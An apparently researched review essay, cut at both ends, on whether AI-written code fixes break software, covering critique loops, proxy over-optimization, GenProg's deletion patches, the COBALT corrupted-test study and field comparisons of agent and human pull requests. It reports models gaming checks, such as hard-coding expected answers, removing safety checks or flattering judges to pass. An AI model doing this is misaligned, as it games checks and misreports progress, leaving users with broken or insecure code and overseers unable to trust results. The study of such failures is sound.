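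The backlog has since grown. By October, Anthropic had more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and had reviewed only about 6,000, according to its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the service also sends maintainers proposed fixes. In November, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck counted only 217 fixed Glasswing vulnerabilities, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). With so many reports waiting, it is tempting to check each patch less thoroughly.

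OpenAI has made verification part of its Daybreak program. *Daybreak* (2026) says its Codex Security tool will write a targeted patch and "verify the result", while people choose which changes to apply. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a related effort with the security firm Trail of Bits, in which engineers review each finding before it reaches a project and help develop and test the patches, and the project's maintainers decide what to deploy. Another OpenAI page on Daybreak describes people independently verifying fixes after deployment.

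By June, Codex Security had automatically classed more than 500,000 findings as fixed, and people had marked more than 70,000 as fixed. These figures count only the reported flaws that were resolved. Neither OpenAI's June announcements nor Anthropic's May update gives the share of patches that broke something else.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that took part in Glasswing, let the model write patches. A few of those that went out fixed the original bug but broke something else the code depended on, according to Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare doesn't say how many patches it tried, so its report doesn't show how often this happened. It also warns against rushing patches. Some security teams now aim to deploy a patch within two hours of a vulnerability's disclosure, but teams whose regression tests take a day would have to skip them to do that. In Cloudflare's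 experience, the bugs that result from skipping these tests tend to be worse than the ones the patches were meant to fix.

### More rounds, better checks

The repair rate (α) is the probability that one revision turns incorrect work into correct work, and the damage rate (β) is the probability that it does the reverse. On the optimistic view, good checks should keep β small, so extra rounds of revision should help or at worst achieve nothing. Success should level off as the remaining flaws become too hard for the model to fix, but it should not fall. Whether this happens in practice depends on how much damage the revisions do from round to round.

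*Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026) used an older open model, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, to extend existing code, with up to four rounds of repair guided by compiler messages and test errors. The gains levelled off, with most of the successful repairs coming in the first round. With basic instructions, the model succeeded within five tries on 84.5% of tasks, and a tool that supplied more context raised this to 96.2%. Test failures seem to have been a poor substitute for knowing the surrounding code, which fits the view that bad fixes are ordinary maintenance errors. This result is also compatible with the view that reliable checks help, since knowledge of the code can raise the repair rate while checks limit the damage.

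They differ more over what should happen if only the checks improve and the model's knowledge stays the same. On the optimistic view, damage should still fall, and the remaining faults should be in behavior that no check covered. The second prediction is too easy to satisfy, because any fault that gets past a correct test suite is by definition one the suite didn't cover. A fair test requires deciding which checks count as reliable before the loop runs, then judging the results with other checks that the model never saw.

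## The view that critique loops satisfy the complaint and lose the goal

Suppose a reviewer objects that a claim in a report has no evidence. The writer could find evidence, delete the claim, or reword it until it no longer asserts anything. A reviewer who checks only whether the unsupported claim is still there will accept any of these edits.

People who hold the third view of AI repair expect critique loops to produce a lot of deleting and rewording. They agree that checks reject some bad edits. But a loop that keeps whatever passes a check will also keep edits that pass for the wrong reasons, and these are often easier to find than real repairs. The model doesn't have to intend this, or even know that the check is weak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) points out that keeping the outputs with high scores can be enough to make a rare scoring error common.

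### The goal and the complaint

Let R(w) be how well a piece of work, w, serves its purpose, and let R̂(w) be the visible proxy that the loop tries to raise. If the loop responds to a single complaint, the proxy has only two values:

R̂(w) = 1 if the complaint no longer applies to w, and 0 if it still does

Wahi uses the same symbols for the intended and proxy rewards, and treats it as a sign of over-optimization when the proxy rises while the intended reward falls. For an edit that turns w into w′, this means

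R̂(w′) > R̂(w) and R(w′) < R(w)

Anyone can check R̂, but researchers can only estimate R, usually with held-out tests or human ratings.

A single complaint is an especially narrow proxy. In the calendar example, Patches A, B and C all score 1, although only C is correct. A patch that removed 1900 from the calendar would also score 1. Users don't report the years that work, so the score doesn't measure whether those years still work after the edit. A full test suite is also a proxy, but it at least covers some behavior nobody complained about.

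*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) summarizes a strict standard for safe proxies from Skalse and colleagues, who call a proxy "unhackable" only if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. A single complaint clearly fails this test, but so do almost all other proxies, many of which are still useful. Wahi gives the example of a score that overstates the quality of all work by the same amount. Selecting on that score does no harm because it still ranks the work correctly. The harm depends on whether the proxy overrates the particular edits that the loop is likely to produce.

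### When selection lowers quality

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose each attempt to fix a flaw has a probability a of repairing it and a probability h of hiding it, for example by disabling the feature that fails. All other attempts leave the complaint standing, so the loop rejects them. If a repair raises R by g and hiding the flaw lowers R by l, the average change in R per accepted edit is

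(a × g − h × l) / (a + h)

Accepted edits therefore lower R on average when h × l is greater than a × g. They leave it unchanged on average when the two are equal, or when the model never finds a repair and hiding the flaw doesn't lower R. That last case might arise if the complaint was trivial or the edit changed only the wording the critic disliked.

When a flaw is hard to fix, a critique loop is much more likely to end with the flaw hidden than repaired. The table below illustrates this with invented rates. The model hides the flaw in 5% of its attempts whether the flaw is easy or hard, but it repairs an easy flaw in 50% of attempts and a hard one in only 1%. The loop stops at the first edit that ends the complaint.

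| Flaw | Repaired, one attempt | Hidden, one attempt | Repaired, up to 20 attempts | Hidden, up to 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 5% | 91% | 9% |
| Hard | 1% | 5% | 12% | 59% |

Repeated attempts mostly help with the easy flaw. For the hard one, going from one attempt to 20 raises the chance of a real repair from 1% to 12%, but also raises the chance of hiding the flaw from 5% to 59%. A loop that stopped after one attempt would usually have left the flaw visible, so someone could still deal with it.

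In this example, extra attempts don't change the ratio of repairs to hidden flaws. They can change it when a judge gives graded scores and the loop keeps the highest-scoring output. Wahi gives an artificial example with five possible outputs, where the judge overrates two poor outputs that seldom occur. A single random output has an average true quality of 0.31. Drawing eight and keeping the one with the best score raises this to 0.68, because the selection mostly avoids the common bad outputs. With thousands of draws, quality falls to about 0.10, because at least one of the rare overrated outputs almost always appears and gets the highest score. If the judge overrates the most common poor output, more draws lower quality from the start.

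Real scoring models produce a similar variety of curves. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), Khalaf and colleagues used trained scoring models to choose the best of several answers, then measured the results with a separate, more trusted score. As selection increased, the trusted score sometimes rose briefly and then fell, sometimes fell immediately, and sometimes stayed low for a while before recovering. The problem was worse when the scoring models had learned from less data or from data with more errors. So more selection doesn't always do harm, and a rising score in the early rounds is weak evidence about later rounds.

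### Why a good proxy stops working

Complaints are usually related to quality, since a program with fewer open bug reports is probably better than a similar one with more. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain why the correlation between a proxy and the true reward can fail once somebody optimizes for the proxy. They require only that the two correlate under a base policy, which is some normal way of behaving. They define reward hacking as what happens when a system optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

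One of their examples is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. A system trained to maximize average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that cars already on the highway could move freely while the others waited indefinitely. The true reward, which penalizes total commuting time, became about 25 times worse than under ordinary driving. Human drivers almost never block an on-ramp for long, so this weakness in the proxy had not shown up in their driving.

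Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly this can go. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under normal behavior, and let ΔR̂ and ΔR be the improvements in each, measured in standard deviations. Let χ² measure how far the new behavior departs from the normal kind. Then

ΔR ≥ (1/r) × (ΔR̂ − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5 standard deviations when the χ² divergence from the base policy is 1. When the divergence is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward might have fallen. The result applies only to behavior that sometimes occurs under the base policy. It also concerns long-run averages, so it doesn't give an exact bound for one edit to one program.

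It does suggest that repairs are safer when they change little of what a program does, which is different from changing little of its text. Deleting one line can disable a whole feature. Wahi similarly notes that a one-line instruction in a prompt can substantially alter a model's behavior.

### Repair by deletion

Programmers ran into this problem well before language models could write code. GenProg, a repair tool from the early 2010s, took a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which failed. It randomly deleted code or copied it from elsewhere in the program, and favored versions that passed more tests. In 2012 its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real software.

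In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches generated by GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE. They first checked whether each patch really gave the right output on the tests, and then whether it was correct.

| Tool | Patches examined | Passed the tests | Correct | Passed, but amounted to one deletion |
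|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

The last column counts patches that had the same effect as removing a single piece of code or inserting an early exit. Only five of GenProg's 110 patches that passed the tests were correct, and those five covered just two of the 105 bugs. The benchmark also partly explains the poor result, since 36 of its 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what a program did rather than faults.

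Most of the reported patches had not even passed the tests. Many of the test scripts for libtiff, an image library, checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, so a patch could produce the wrong image and still count as a pass. The tests for the programming language PHP were written in PHP, and GenProg ran them on the version it had patched. If a patch made PHP crash while running the test script, GenProg could count the crash as a pass. GenProg tried many edits without being told to look for these loopholes, and the scripts accepted incorrect ones.

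The patches that did pass often removed something useful. One libtiff bug was a faulty check for numbers too large for the program to store. One test covered a false alarm from this check, but no test covered a number that really was too large. The patches removed the check, which reopened an old vulnerability that let attackers run their own code. A patch for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

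Qi, Long and colleagues built Kali, a tool that does little except delete code, to see how much deletion alone could achieve. It found patches that passed the tests for 27 bugs, compared with 18 for GenProg, and correct patches for three, compared with two. Deleting code is sometimes the right fix, but passing the tests is poor evidence of a repair if a tool that mostly deletes code does as well as one that searches more widely.

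The researchers then corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all of them wrong. After they added tests for those too, it produced none. These changes stopped the bad patches but led to no new repairs, probably because GenProg could rarely construct the right edit. A later system could construct correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could have constructed only three of those patches. GenProg was therefore much like the model facing the hard flaw in the table of invented rates. Current AI models can read a bug report and write new logic, so they are far more likely to find a real repair.

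### Measuring the gap with held-out tests

Reading patches one by one takes a lot of work and judgment. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) measured the gap automatically in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* by giving each program two sets of tests. They collected 998 faulty student versions of six short programs from an introductory course. The instructor wrote one set of tests from the assignment, and software generated the other from a correct solution. A tool could use one set to build a patch, while the researchers kept the other back to judge it.

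GenProg found a patch that passed all of the instructor's tests for about 60% of the faulty programs it tried. Those patches passed a median of 75.0% and a mean of 68.7% of the held-out tests. RSRepair, which this study calls TrpAutoRepair, had the same median and a mean of 72.1%. These patches overfit, since they passed the visible tests without doing what the assignment required. The programs may have already failed some of the held-out tests before they were patched.

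In one example of the damage, a student's function was supposed to return the middle of three numbers, but it failed when the third number was the middle one and the second was the smallest. GenProg was given the software-generated tests, and the instructor's tests were held out. Only one of the tests it was given had a second number smaller than the first, and the right answer to that test happened to be the third number. GenProg's patch returned the third number in nearly every case where the second was smaller than the first.

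| Input | Right answer | Before the patch | After the patch | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 | Wrong | Right | Visible |
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | Wrong | Right | Held out |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | Right | Wrong | Held out |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | Right | Wrong | Held out |

GenProg's patch fixed one ordering of the numbers and broke two others, but it passed every visible test. With a different random seed, GenProg produced a reasonable patch for the same program, and that patch passed the same tests.

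Patches passed more of the held-out tests when the tool had more of the visible tests to work with. The instructor's tests also led to much better patches than the software-generated tests did. GenProg normally strips unnecessary changes from a patch, but Smith and colleagues found no significant difference in patch quality when they turned this step off.

They also report that both tools were more likely to harm than help programs that already passed most of their tests. Their detailed results support this more strongly for TrpAutoRepair, which did worse the better the original program was, and often left the program worse than before. GenProg showed a slight trend in the other direction and, on balance, left the better programs about as good as they were. A nearly correct program has more working behavior to lose, so the pattern would also fit the view that bad fixes are ordinary errors.

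The students overfitted too. They could see how many of the instructor's tests their programs passed but not the tests themselves, and their final versions often failed held-out tests. The difference between students and tools was not statistically significant. This weakens any claim that only machines overfit, but the students were beginners who earned marks for each test passed, so they also had a reason to work towards the tests.

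### Essays that please the judge

GenProg selected among random edits. A language model can respond to a critic's feedback, so it may need far fewer attempts to satisfy the critic. Two 2024 papers, by different researchers named Pan, studied models revising their work over several rounds. Both papers describe in-context reward hacking, in which repeated feedback within a session raises a proxy score, without any retraining, while the intended quality stalls or falls.

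Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues studied side effects in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*. According to *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), in one of their experiments a model repeatedly rewrote tweets to get more engagement, as judged by simulated people, and the tweets became more toxic. The goal was engagement and didn't include toxicity, so the experiment doesn't show the tweets getting worse at what the judges were scoring.

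Jane Pan and her colleagues tested that more direct case in the second paper. They began with 23 college application essays written by people. One instance of a language model, the judge, scored an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. Another instance of the same model, the author, rewrote it. After five rounds, each essay had six versions. The judge, the author and the human raters all used the same guidelines, which covered grammar and punctuation, depth, detail and style. The researchers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long obsolete.

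The researchers hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to rate the essays. Three people rated each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay, so the raters couldn't reward an essay simply for having changed. They also had an "offline" judge, the same model with the same guidelines, score each version without seeing the earlier discussion.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ratings and stayed high, while the human ratings fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ratings. So the model could score these essays much as people did, and it scored them too high only when it had taken part in the revisions.

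The size of the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings depended on how much history the judge and the author saw. Each could see either one or three earlier rounds, which gave four combinations and 92 sequences of essays per model. When both saw the same number of rounds, the judge's scores clearly diverged from the human ratings, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the gap was not statistically significant. The amount of history alone can't explain this, since the pairs with unequal histories saw more rounds in total than the pair that saw one each. Jane Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the guidelines in the same way.

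GPT-4 did better. Its judge still gave higher scores than the human raters did, but the human ratings rose in the later rounds. The subject of the feedback mattered too. With GPT-3.5, both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human ratings levelled off after one round or declined in the last few. Grammar has fairly clear rules, so a complaint about it is a good guide to what needs fixing, but a model can more easily satisfy a request for more vivid detail without improving the essay.

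This is the clearest evidence for the view outside software, but it comes from 23 essays of one kind. The human ratings mostly stopped improving and then fell near the end, so five rounds were probably too few to show whether quality would have kept falling.

### When the complaint is wrong

In a later experiment, part of *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models would abandon correct work to satisfy a mistaken complaint. For each of 184 programming problems, they swapped the expected answers of two visible tests. A model wrote a program, then revised it for up to eight rounds, receiving one failing test as feedback each time. It could not change the tests. Hidden tests, all of them correct, measured the program's true quality.

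In one case, the first program passed every correct test, visible and hidden. The model then saw one of the corrupted tests and changed the program to satisfy it, which made it fail most of the hidden tests. All six models in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two leading models of late 2025, scored lower after revision. For most of them, the largest drop came at the first revision. GPT-5 tended to follow whichever test it had seen last, so it often undid the damage when a correct test came up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got steadily worse, although it improved over the rounds when all the tests were correct.

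The researchers sorted the bad edits into types, mostly with GPT-5's help. Hard-coding, in which the program returns the expected answer for a particular input, was relatively rare in most models. More often, the model seems to have treated its original reading of the problem as wrong and rewrote the program to solve a different one. This accounted for 40–70% of the bad edits in most models. It only partly supports the view that loops reward satisfying the complaint, because a conscientious programmer who trusted the tests might make the same honest mistake based on false information.

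Further training provides stronger evidence for this view. Bad edits by Qwen3 8B, a small model, rose from 229 to 855 after two stages of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful programs. The share that involved hard-coding rose from about a third to half. The trained model also wrote more correct programs that an edit could break, which may explain some of the increase but would not obviously explain the shift towards hard-coding. When Chen, Chen and colleagues added examples with corrupted tests to the training, bad edits fell to 85, and the model's score on the corrupted problems rose from 47.7% to 50.5% over eight rounds instead of falling. Its score on a separate set of problems dropped slightly, and it may have become too reluctant to act on correct feedback there.

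Judges that have no reference answer can also be easy to satisfy because of how their instructions are worded. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), Zhou had language models judge the same 1,920 candidate solutions under strict and lenient instructions. The study selected the best of 16 candidates and used unit tests to determine which solutions were correct. Changing one word in the instructions made judges from the Llama and Mistral families go from rejecting too many solutions to accepting far too many. A loop built on such a judge could therefore report progress because of the wording of its instructions, even if the programs still had the same faults.

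Wahi's September 2026 paper connects these cases. It compares three ways of optimizing against a score: training a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting its prompt. The paper reports no new experiments on language models, but it draws on problems Wahi observed in production. In one, a revised prompt raised an AI judge's approval rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary the judge favored. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change, so R̂ rose while R stayed flat.

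In another incident, incorrect reference labels led the optimization to remove correct rules from a prompt. That lowered R, and the error could affect every later task that used the prompt, whereas a flawed revision to an essay spoils only that essay. Persistent instructions are at least easy to read and restore, while a bad habit learned in training is hard to find in a model's weights. Wahi doesn't rank any of the three methods as safest, since the result depends on which errors in the score each method can reach.

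### What the view predicts

If critique loops optimize for ending the complaint, damage should concentrate in behavior that the visible checks don't cover. Random errors would produce the same pattern, because good tests would catch them in the behavior they cover. The form of the bad edits better distinguishes the two explanations. Random mistakes should often leave the complaint standing or break something unrelated to it. Selection for R̂ should produce many edits that end the complaint through shortcuts, such as removing a check, weakening a claim or treating one input as a special case. GenProg's deletions fit this second pattern very well, while the mixture of hard-coding and what look like honest misunderstandings in *COBALT* fits it less well.

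If this view is right, more pressure to pass the visible check, whether from more rounds, more attempts per round or more training to satisfy feedback, should also widen the gap between visible and held-out scores, at least once the easy repairs are gone. If bad fixes are ordinary errors, the risk per edit should not rise with that pressure as long as the edits stay equally large and difficult. The benchmark *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures reward hacking by coding agents on long tasks, where there is more room for such pressure to build.

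The effect of greater ability is harder to predict. A more capable model is more likely to find a real repair, which may be why GPT-4 improved the essays when GPT-3.5 did not. But it may also be better at finding changes that merely satisfy a weak check. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* cites earlier research in which more capable agents raised the proxy reward but lowered the true reward, which dropped suddenly once their ability passed a certain level. Evidence that newer models do less damage would therefore count against the view only if they had faced equally hard flaws and equally weak checks.

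## Do models' patches break more than developers' patches?

The three views predict different results when models and developers fix the same kind of software. If models make ordinary maintenance errors, their patches should break code about as often as patches by developers who know it equally well. If good checks make repair safe, models may write worse first drafts than developers, but the gap should shrink among changes that pass tests and review. If critique loops optimize for making the complaint stop, security should suffer most, because tests seldom cover it.

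A fair comparison would give models and developers the same tasks, put their patches through the same review, and search for faults in the same way for the same length of time. Each existing study fails at least one of these conditions, and the failures don't all favor the same side.

### The same issues, fixed twice

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) made the largest comparison on identical tasks, and have since added newer systems to it. They used SWE-bench, which pairs real issues from Python projects with the patches developers eventually merged. For each of about 21,000 issues, they gave Llama 3.3, an open 70-billion-parameter model from late 2024, the text of the issue and the files the developers had changed. The model produced its own patch by writing out new versions of those files in full.

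The researchers looked only for security flaws. They checked each changed file before and after the patch with three static analysis tools, which search code for risky patterns without running it. They counted a warning only if it first appeared after the patch and at least two tools reported something new in the same file. The first author then read the code behind each remaining warning and threw out false alarms, such as warnings about a weak hash function in code unrelated to security.

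This process confirmed 135 new vulnerabilities in Llama's patches and 12 in the developers' patches for the same issues. New vulnerabilities were rare, affecting about 0.6% of the issues for Llama and 0.06% for the developers. Many of the flaws in Llama's patches let an attacker's input run as a command or as part of the program. In Qiskit, a library for quantum computing, Llama's patch ran user-supplied text directly as Python code, while the developers' patch strictly filtered the text first.

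Another issue asked for better password hashing, the scrambling that protects stored passwords if someone steals them. The project already used Argon2, which is deliberately slow to hinder guessing. Llama could have strengthened it, but instead wrote a new scheme around SHA-256, which lacks that protection. Someone who checked only for a new hashing scheme might have accepted the patch. This fits the view that models address the complaint without achieving its goal, but a programmer who knew little about passwords could have made the same mistake.

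### How firm the ratio is

The ratio of 11 to 1 depends heavily on the filtering. Before filtering, the tools produced almost the same number of new warnings for both sets of patches, 1,440 for Llama's and 1,398 for the developers'. Requiring two tools to agree cut these to 185 and 17, and manual checking then removed a similar share of each.

A real flaw that only one tool can recognize never reached the manual check. Sajadi and colleagues reviewed 60 of the discarded warnings and found six that pointed to newly added insecure code, four in developers' patches and two in AI-written ones. They caution that this sample is too small to estimate how many flaws the rule missed. If 5% of the discarded warnings on each side were real, the totals would be about 198 for Llama and 81 for the developers. Llama would still look worse, but by a much smaller ratio of 2.4.

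The method also misses any flaw that none of the tools can detect, and it doesn't check for ordinary regressions. A patch that broke a feature would count as clean if it introduced no security flaw.

The comparison was also unequal because the developers' patches were final versions that their projects had accepted, while Llama's were first drafts that nobody had read. Sajadi and colleagues left Llama's drafts unreviewed to measure the model without human help. Llama also wrote out whole files, so it could have altered code unrelated to the issue. But it didn't have to find the right files, which is often a large part of the work. The study is therefore good evidence about the risk of merging such drafts unread, but weaker evidence about how Llama and a developer would compare under the same review.

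### Agents and a newer model

The researchers also examined GPT-5.4 nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI, and four coding agents on the 2,294 issues in SWE-bench's test set. An agent can explore a project and take many steps before it submits a patch, while a standalone model like Llama has to answer using only what it is given.

| Source of the patches | Issues in the set | New vulnerabilities | Issues affected |
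|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 135 | 131 |
| Developers | 21,294 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 | 2,294 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 3 | 3 |
| Developers | 2,294 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenHands | 2,294 | 44 | 11 |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 4 | 4 |
| AutoCodeRover | 2,294 | 3 | 3 |
| HoneyComb | 2,294 | 2 | 2 |

Most of the numbers for the test set are too small to rank the models and developers. GPT-5.4 nano had three vulnerabilities and the developers had two, but chance could easily have reversed that order.

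OpenHands is the exception, but 35 of its 44 vulnerabilities came from three issues. The other nine were spread over eight issues, much like Llama's. For one of the three, OpenHands produced a patch more than 500,000 lines long, which any reviewer would notice. The researchers had already excluded warnings from test files, from scripts that OpenHands wrote to reproduce bugs, and from packages it had left in the project. The total of 44 mostly reflects a few runs in which the agent rewrote far more than the issue required.

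One of OpenHands' smaller failures would be easier to miss, because a test for the original crash would pass. In Django, a form check crashed because a sorting instruction ended up in a part of a database query that didn't allow it. The developers removed the sorting instruction before building the query. OpenHands bypassed Django's query system and wrote the query by hand, inserting field names directly into its text. This could stop the crash, but it removed a protection that Django normally provides, so a malicious field name could change what the query did.

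Vulnerable patches tended to touch more files than other patches by the same system (an average of 1.72 versus 1.25 for Llama). This fits the idea that an edit does more damage when it can affect more behavior, although Llama's vulnerable patches were also shorter than average. None of the agents' vulnerabilities matched one that developers had introduced in the same file for the same issue, so the agents weren't just repeating developers' mistakes.

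### What happens after a merge

Field studies address the more practical question of how often a change causes trouble after a project has accepted it. Three of them draw on AIDev, a collection of pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code), so their results are not fully independent. The results differ because each study counted something different.

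Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed merged pull requests from 2025 for 30 days. They looked for later fixes that edited at least one of the same files, then used human annotators and a language model to decide whether each fix repaired the earlier change. Such repairs followed 3.68% of 2,012 agent merges and 2.34% of 4,063 human merges. Within the same projects, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agent merges as for human merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

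This is the best field evidence that agents' changes need more correction. But the study counted a fix only if it shared a file with the original change, so it would miss faults that appeared and were repaired in other files. The merges also included every kind of work, not just bug fixes. And agents wrote 69.6% of the fixes to their own merges. If asking an agent for a follow-up takes a minute, its users may correct small flaws that a busy developer would leave alone. That would raise the agents' rate even if their changes were no worse.

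Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, did not find that agents introduced bugs more often than developers. They matched 2,275 merged agent pull requests with 2,275 human ones from the same Python projects and periods, then traced later bug fixes back to the changes that had introduced the faulty code. They divided each project's use of agents into four stages. Agents had a lower rate of bug-inducing changes in all four, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last, where it was negligible in size.

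The tracing is error-prone. In an earlier evaluation of the same software, only 39% of the changes it flagged had introduced bugs, and it found 67% of the changes that had. Errors like these make two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose the software flags 10% of human changes, 3.9% correctly and 6.1% wrongly. If agents' changes introduced bugs twice as often but were wrongly flagged at the same rate, the software would flag 13.9% of them (7.8% correctly and 6.1% wrongly), so a true ratio of 2 would appear as 1.4. The study is decent evidence against a very large difference, but it could easily miss a moderate one.

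Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also found that agents' changes caused fewer bugs in the later stages, and suggest that better models or more experienced reviewers may explain the drop. Their data end in November 2025, so bugs in the later changes had less time to surface, which may also explain it.

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) used an archive of more than 180 million code repositories. For each bug fix by a person, they checked whether an AI agent had made the previous change to the same file. If agents caused bugs at the average rate, their share of these previous changes should roughly equal their share of all changes in the project. Their actual share was 0.33 times the expected share for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. Khosravani and Mockus treat this as evidence against the idea that AI changes systematically introduce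 more defects.

However, they counted only fixes written by people, and agents fix much of their own work. In the data of Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, people wrote 27.4% of the fixes to agents' merges and 89.1% of the fixes to human merges. If that split held here, an agent that caused bugs exactly as often as people do, and made a small share of a project's changes, would score about

0.274 / 0.891 ≈ 0.31

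Claude Code's 0.33 would then mean it was about as safe as people, not three times as safe. This correction is rough, because the split comes from different data that included very few fixes to Claude Code's merges, but it is large enough to remove most of the apparent advantage.

Khosravani and Mockus also counted reverts, in which a project undoes a change completely. Projects using Claude Code reverted 1.1% of its changes and 1.6% of human changes. Aider's changes were also reverted less often than human changes in the same projects (0.17% against 0.90%), but OpenHands' changes were reverted more often (1.38% against 1.03%). Reverts are a useful sign of serious problems, but projects also revert sound changes when their plans shift.

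### The kind of work matters

Some changes break other people's programs without containing a bug in the usual sense. If a library renames a function, every program that calls it by the old name will fail. In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) searched pull requests to Python projects for such breaking changes, including removed functions and altered parameters. The table gives the percentage of file-level edits that contained at least one breaking change.

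| Type of work | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| All types studied | 3.45 | 7.40 |
| New features | 2.89 | 7.74 |
| Bug fixes | 2.69 | 5.32 |
| Refactoring | 6.72 | 4.36 |
| Routine upkeep ("chores") | 9.35 | 4.95 |

Agents did better than developers overall and on bug fixes, but worse on refactoring. The refactoring result is more worrying, because refactoring is supposed to reorganize code without changing what it does. A developer who adds a feature may have permission to redesign the library's interface, so some of the developers' breaking changes were probably deliberate. The detector couldn't distinguish these from accidents or determine whether anyone used the changed function.

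The overall comparison therefore depends on how tasks are divided between agents and developers, and people usually decide that. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that agents most often worked on documentation, dependencies and tests, where a mistake is less likely to break the program for its users. Studying only pull requests or only direct changes would also give a misleading picture of Devin's work. Khosravani and Mockus report that 45% of its classified pull requests added features and 27% fixed bugs, while 21% of its classified direct changes added features and 46% fixed bugs.

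### Review before the count

Merged changes are also a selected group. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that projects merged 76.80% of agents' closed pull requests and 82.82% of human ones. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) notes that this disadvantage is especially large for agents' bug fixes. If reviewers reject the worst patches, field studies will understate how often agents write bad ones, but may still correctly measure how many reach users.

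The difference is probably modest. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that most rejections of agents' changes stemmed from the project's circumstances, such as another developer having already made the change. Of the agent pull requests that were merged, 54.9% needed no revision, and agents' and developers' changes did not differ significantly in how often they needed it.

When changes are reviewed, people take part somewhat less often if an agent wrote them. In projects that received both kinds of change, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that people were the only reviewers for 8.08% of the reviewed agent pull requests and 25.21% of the reviewed human ones. Including changes that people and AI tools reviewed together brings the shares with a human reviewer to about 42% and 47%. These shares don't measure exactly how often people looked for faults, because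 many of the comments on agents' changes were instructions to the agent and some reviewers leave no trace.

The "human" group may include a lot of AI-written code, because many tools leave no mark on the changes they help to write and researchers count those changes as human. This would make the two groups' rates look closer than they are, and the distortion grows as more developers use such tools.

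| Study | Same tasks? | Review before the count | Time for faults to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sajadi and colleagues | Yes | Developers' patches only | None, as tools scanned the code |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | No, but same projects | Both sides, to varying degrees | 30 days |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | No, but same projects and periods | Both sides, to varying degrees | Until November 2025 |
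| Khosravani and Mockus | No, but same projects | Varied by project | Until late 2025 |
| Ferdous and colleagues | No, but grouped by type of work | Not required | None, as a tool scanned the code |

The gap between models' and developers' patches is widest for unreviewed drafts. For merged changes, the differences are small, with some favoring models and others developers. Reliable checks could explain this pattern, but the field studies also involved easier work, newer models and different kinds of fault, any of which could have narrowed the gap even without review.

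### Building on an agent's code

A patch can pass every test and still leave the code harder to repair next time. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested this under more controlled conditions than those in the field studies. They took 1,377 tasks from four collections of real software issues and removed the contents of the functions involved, leaving only an outline. An agent then rewrote the missing code. The researchers kept its version only if it did not already solve the issue and passed every test that the developers' original passed. Next, an agent tried to fix the real issue twice, starting once from the developers' code and once from the rewritten code.

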